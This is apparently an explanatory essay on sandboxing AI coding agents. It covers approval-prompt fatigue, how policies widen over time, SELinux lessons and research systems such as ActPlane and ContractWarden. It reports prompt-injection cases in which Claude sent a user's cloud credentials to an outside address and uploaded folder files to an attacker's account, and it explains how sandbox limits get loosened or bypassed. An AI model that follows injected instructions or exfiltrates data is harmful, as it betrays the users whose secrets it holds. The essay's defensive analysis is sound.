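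Under strict defaults, people may have to consider exceptions from an agent's first command. In the code editor Zed, the agent's default sandbox forbids writes to `.git` and all network requests. Fetching the latest code needs both, so an agent that starts a bug fix this way would first have to request an exception.

### From one refused connection to a permanent rule

Suppose one of the project's packages comes from the company's own package server, `packages.acme.example`, which the OpenShell policy doesn't list. As NVIDIA describes the approval process, the following would happen:

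1. pip asks for a connection to the server on port 443. No policy block lists that host, so OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt.
2. The developer runs `openshell term`, which opens a screen of blocked requests. It shows the host, the port and the program that asked, here `/usr/bin/python3.12`.
3. The developer approves or denies the request.
4. After an approval, OpenShell adds the host to the running sandbox's policy, and the agent can run pip again.

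The screen doesn't give the developer enough information to decide whether to approve a connection. pip and the tests both run in Python, so a malicious package that contacted its author's server during the tests would produce the same kind of entry as pip downloading a dependency. To tell them apart, the developer has to check whether the project's dependency list names the server and what the agent was running at the time, which takes much longer than pressing the approve key.

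The approval also outlasts the installation. OpenShell saves it as a new revision of the sandbox's policy, according to NVIDIA. If A(0) is the set of allow rules at the start and a1 to an are the approvals, the set after n approvals is:

`A(n) = A(0) ∪ {a1, a2, …, an}`

Approving a request never removes a rule. If twenty tasks in the same sandbox each needed one new host, the next task starts with access to all twenty and may need none of them. Even an approval that covers only the Python interpreter is broader than necessary, because the interpreter also runs the tests. The approval lets both the package installer and the tests reach the package server, when only the installer needs to.

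Destroying the sandbox removes its approvals, but a replacement may inherit them. In NVIDIA's NemoClaw, rebuilding or cloning a sandbox preserves its current policy, including changes made on the approval screen. A developer who rebuilds a sandbox to get a clean start should compare its policy with the original policy file.

NVIDIA recommends the approval screen for exploratory work and written rules for hosts that the work needs regularly. The developer can add such a rule while the sandbox is running:

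`openshell policy update bugfix --add-endpoint packages.acme.example:443:read-only:rest:enforce`

In this command, `bugfix` is the name of the sandbox. The rule permits only read requests on port 443, and the proxy refuses anything else. NVIDIA's example of this command doesn't name a program, so the developer should print the resulting policy and check which programs can use the new entry. Adding the entry to the project's policy file as well lets colleagues review it.

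Updates can break policy rules. If the policy allows `/usr/local/bin/agent` to call the model and a new version installs the agent in `/opt/agent/bin`, the proxy refuses every call. This is easy to fix because the log shows the new path. A tool that starts contacting a new host is harder to deal with, because the developer has to find out whether its maintainers or an attacker made the change.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

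Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept every dialogue.

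Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers on their own machines. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, auto mode, in which a model reviews actions instead of the user and which blocked 89% of the same commands. Real developers may well do better than the testers' 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better to be reliable.

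Developers rate their own attention more highly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked risky requests, such as writes, deletions and requests for more privileges, more closely.

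A sandbox may make people less careful about requests it does little to contain. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. That makes sense for commands that stay inside the sandbox, but if those commands run without asking, most of the remaining prompts are requests to leave the sandbox or widen its policy. Isolation offers little protection if the user approves one of those by mistake.

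Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for a careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, a correct bug fix looks the same whether or not a test script read the developer's SSH key while the agent was working.

Asking the user to approve an action is a weak check when an attacker has tricked that user into requesting it. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A policy that hid the credentials folder or blocked connections to that address would have stopped the theft.

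### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't say how many people used it, for how long, for what kinds of task, or how it measured the reduction. Its staff probably know the product better than most customers do.

The 84% figure measures a reduction in interruptions, which the sandbox's limits don't produce by themselves. Anthropic documents two modes for Claude Code's sandbox, both with the same file and network restrictions. In auto-allow mode, commands that can run in the sandbox do so without asking. In regular permissions mode, even sandboxed commands go through the usual prompts. The reduction therefore comes from the decision to stop asking, which the restrictions make much safer. Turning off the prompts without any sandbox would reduce interruptions even further,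 so the 84% isn't evidence of how much harm the sandbox prevents.

The figure also leaves out the work of writing and repairing settings. Permanently approving a host widens the policy but improves the figure, because Claude Code won't ask about that host again.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were most alert. Fewer prompts might help people concentrate on those that remain, but if developers miss dangerous commands at a similar rate, most of the protection has to come from actions the sandbox blocks automatically.

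Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. The 40% figure is lower than Anthropic's, but the two aren't comparable because Cursor counts how often the agent stops and Anthropic counts prompts. Neither company has published the underlying counts.

### What SELinux and AppArmor users got wrong

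Administrators had similar trouble with SELinux and AppArmor long before coding agents existed. A classic SELinux mistake is to write a web page in a home folder and then move it to the web server's folder. The file keeps its old label, so SELinux stops the server from reading it, even though the ordinary permissions look correct. A single command restores the right label, but an administrator who doesn't know about labels sees only "permission denied" and may switch SELinux to permissive mode, its version of audit mode. SELinux then no longer restricts any program on the machine, and because the page loads, nothing prompts the administrator to turn enforcement back on.

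Tools that write rules from logs created another risk, because if the program was already misbehaving, the rules they suggest permit the misbehaviour. `audit2allow` turns SELinux's logged refusals into rules that would permit them. AppArmor's `aa-logprof` shows the user each logged request and offers to allow it, deny it or replace the path with a broader pattern. Both save a lot of work, but they base their suggestions on what the program did, whether or not it should have done it.

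In 2011, Schreuders, McGill and Payne published a usability study comparing SELinux and AppArmor with their own system, FBAC-LSM, in which users describe what an application is for, such as browsing the web, and the system supplies the detailed rules. The policies participants made with FBAC-LSM were more likely to end up enforced and left the applications less exposed, without stopping them from working. The researchers were testing their own design, but the idea is sensible because people usually know what a program is for and rarely know which files it opens.

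In 2004, the Linux distribution Fedora narrowed its SELinux policy. It first shipped a policy that covered the whole system, but left SELinux off by default. Its next release turned SELinux on by default with a policy that confined selected network services and left most other programs unconfined. SELinux later let administrators make a single domain permissive, so they could test one program's rules while SELinux kept enforcing the rules for other programs.

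Agent sandboxes have adopted some of these lessons. Their defaults are based on a project folder, which any developer understands, and OpenShell's audit mode applies to one endpoint at a time. But OpenShell's approval screen has the same weakness as `aa-logprof`, because it also builds the policy from whatever the code tried to do. This is riskier with agents, since some of the code may be hostile.

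### What each way of loosening a policy costs

When a strict policy gets in the way, people have several ways to relax it:

| Method | What it opens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Preset | Every host in a ready-made list | Until someone removes it |
| Broad pattern | Anything that matches, including programs nobody has written yet | Until someone narrows it |
| Exempted command | Everything outside the sandbox that the command can reach | Until someone removes the exemption |
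| Retry outside the sandbox | The same, for one command | One run |
| Audit mode | Every request that the audited rule would refuse | Until someone turns on enforcement |

Presets are convenient but rarely fit the task. By default, NVIDIA's NemoClaw suggests presets for JavaScript and Python packages, Hugging Face, the Homebrew package manager and a search service. The bug fix needs only the Python one. One preset can also override another's limits. The `brew` preset gives unrestricted access to GitHub's server for raw files, while `brew-balanced` allows only reading. Adding `brew-balanced` to a sandbox that already has `brew` doesn't restrict access, because one matching allow rule is enough to permit a request. Someone has to remove `brew` explicitly. NemoClaw's list of active presets labels the suggested ones "user-added", so a reviewer can't tell which ones somebody chose deliberately.

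Broad patterns are common in Claude Code's permission rules, which decide when it asks the user. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent start any Python script without asking. If the script runs in the sandbox, the file and network limits still apply. Otherwise, the rule may have removed the only check. While auto mode is on, it ignores such broad rules.

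An exemption lets a command run outside the sandbox every time. OpenAI (2026) exempts a few everyday commands for its own engineers. For example, Codex may use `gh pr view` to read a proposed code change on GitHub without asking. This rule specifies the program's first arguments as well as its name, so it is much narrower than Anthropic's suggestion to exempt every `docker` command. The program still runs with the engineer's own access, so the engineer has to trust it to do only what the command appears to ask for.

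Anthropic advises giving a tool another writable folder instead of exempting it from the sandbox. If pip fails because it can't write to its cache, either change would fix the problem. Making the cache writable adds only one folder, but exempting pip would let packages' build scripts, which the sandbox is meant to confine, run with all the developer's access.

Retrying a failed command outside the sandbox is a smaller exception because it applies only to that command. But it depends on a trusted process outside the sandbox that can grant exceptions, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can make that process run a command unsandboxed. Even with these retries turned off in Claude Code, commands on the exemption list still run outside the sandbox.

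Users may give up on the sandbox if exceptions work badly, though the example here is only one complaint. In the forum thread *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, a user complained that the sandbox made commands fail. A reply acknowledged that the agent doesn't always retry with full permissions after the user accepts, especially for git operations such as `git push`. It suggested turning on the "Legacy Terminal Tool", which gives up the sandbox and goes back to a list of pre-approved commands.

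Approving a host can also permit more than the user expects. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com`, which it needs to reach the model. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and it now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that domain. The company's package server probably accepts uploads as well as downloads, so approving it without restrictions would carry the same risk. The read-only rule in the update command lets pip download packages without letting the tests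 publish data there.

A developer can use audit mode to find missing rules at little risk by replaying an old bug fix with dummy credentials. Using it during real work with live credentials is riskier, because it lets through the requests that the rule was written to stop.

### Who should write the rules

A policy could come from the vendor, who knows what common tools need but hasn't seen the project, or from the developer, who knows the project but may be tired of prompts. It could also come with the project, but then whoever controls the repository writes the rules. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of Claude Code running commands from a repository's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees.

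People who decide in advance what to allow may still be prompted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group allowed or denied each action as it came up. Another first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

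The rule writers blocked a smaller share of the 7 unwanted actions, by about 20 percentage points, than the group that decided on each action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted. Their "never" rules blocked everything they covered. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study was a short simulation and Yan recruited some of the rule writers separately after the random assignment. But OpenShell and Claude Code also ask by default about an unlisted host, so their protection in that case depends on the person who answers.

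### Letting the agent add restrictions

Zheng and colleagues argue that the agent should write many of the rules, because it has read the repository and knows the current task. They studied 64 popular repositories with instruction files for agents and found 1,361 statements that told an agent what to do or avoid. Of these, 1,127 concerned something a computer can observe, such as a command or a file's contents. To turn those into enforceable rules, somebody needs the following context:

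| Context needed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| The project | 64.2% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| The task | 9.4% | Don't update dependencies without approval |

The last two rows add up to 73.6%. Many of these statements are conventions for developing software, not limits on access, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of a sandbox's file and network rules need such context. Language models also did most of the labelling, although people checked a sample of 100 statements.

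In ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, the agent translates such statements into rules that the kernel enforces. For the bug fix, one might look like this:

```
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest before committing."
```

ActPlane stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to a Python file, and the agent receives the reason. The rules for a process tree, which ActPlane calls a domain D, are:

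`policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)`

The agent can add local rules but can't remove or weaken the ones it inherits. If an attacker takes over the agent, the rules it added may be worthless, but the inherited rules, which a person loaded beforehand, still hold. The agent's own rules are therefore useful for preventing mistakes, but only the inherited ones can be relied on to protect against attacks.

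A model translated all 607 of the policies that ActPlane can enforce into rule files that compiled, for about 3 cents each. A rule that compiles can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the rules on 190 agent sessions, and ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of the sessions. It detected 77.2% of violations, and the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detections. When the same engine gave no explanation, the agent complied after only 31.4% of detections.

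ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions where the agent had followed the rules, mostly because a rule was too broad. The version without explanations did so only once. This may be because a clear explanation of a mistaken rule persuades an agent to abandon correct work, while a bare error message doesn't.

In a second test, a model wrote rules from the descriptions of 361 workplace tasks before another agent attempted them. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those outcomes. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The test's tasks required an unsafe step, so their descriptions often mentioned the danger, but a task description would not reveal that a package was poisoned.

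ActPlane's agents can only take access away, which is the more basic limitation for strict sandboxes. If an agent can't reach the package server, somebody with higher authority still has to grant it access.

### Having a person authorise each limit

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, give the final decision to a person. The person lists the files and folders that matter, and a model may suggest a setting for each. The person then confirms or changes every suggestion. The result is a contract, a function Γ from the set of listed assets R to three settings:

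`Γ: R → {allow, deny, no_egress}`

"Allow" adds no restriction and "deny" blocks access. Under "no_egress", a process can read the file but can't use the network afterwards, even through a connection it opened earlier. The restriction spreads to anything the process writes and to any process that reads that output. ContractWarden holds the agent's first process until the kernel has the complete contract, so no untrusted code runs before the limits are in place.

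Suppose the project has a `.env` file containing a database password that the tests need. With "no_egress", the tests can read the password but can't send it anywhere, even if they copy it to another file first. This resembles the ClawLess rule that cuts off the network once the agent has read a sensitive file.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They chose properties that matched their own design, so the result shows that the prototype works as they intended, not that it would withstand every attack. On tests that did little except read files, the prototype added about 12% to running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical computer. ActPlane added 137% to 179% on the same physical computer. Its developers measured at most 8.4% on more realistic work, so someone using these tools in practice would probably notice far less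 slowdown than these figures suggest.

In the bug fix, the spreading restriction could cut the harness off from the model. The harness normally reads the tests' output through a pipe, a channel that carries data from one program to another. Judging by the published rules, if the tests have read `.env`, the harness would acquire the restriction too when it reads their output. Nothing inside the task can lift the restriction, and ContractWarden can't make an exception for a single host because it has no allowlist of destinations.

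ContractWarden doesn't protect files missing from its contract, so an unlisted SSH key stays readable. This makes it a denylist by the definition used for sandboxes here. Cui and colleagues suggest combining it with a container or Landlock, which can deny everything else by default.

They also acknowledge that a person can confirm a bad contract, and they ran no user study. The design avoids one problem that Yan found, because it has no "ask" setting and the person must decide on every listed file before the agent starts. A developer could reasonably read a contract with five entries, but might give one with a hundred model-written suggestions no more attention than the prompts it replaces.
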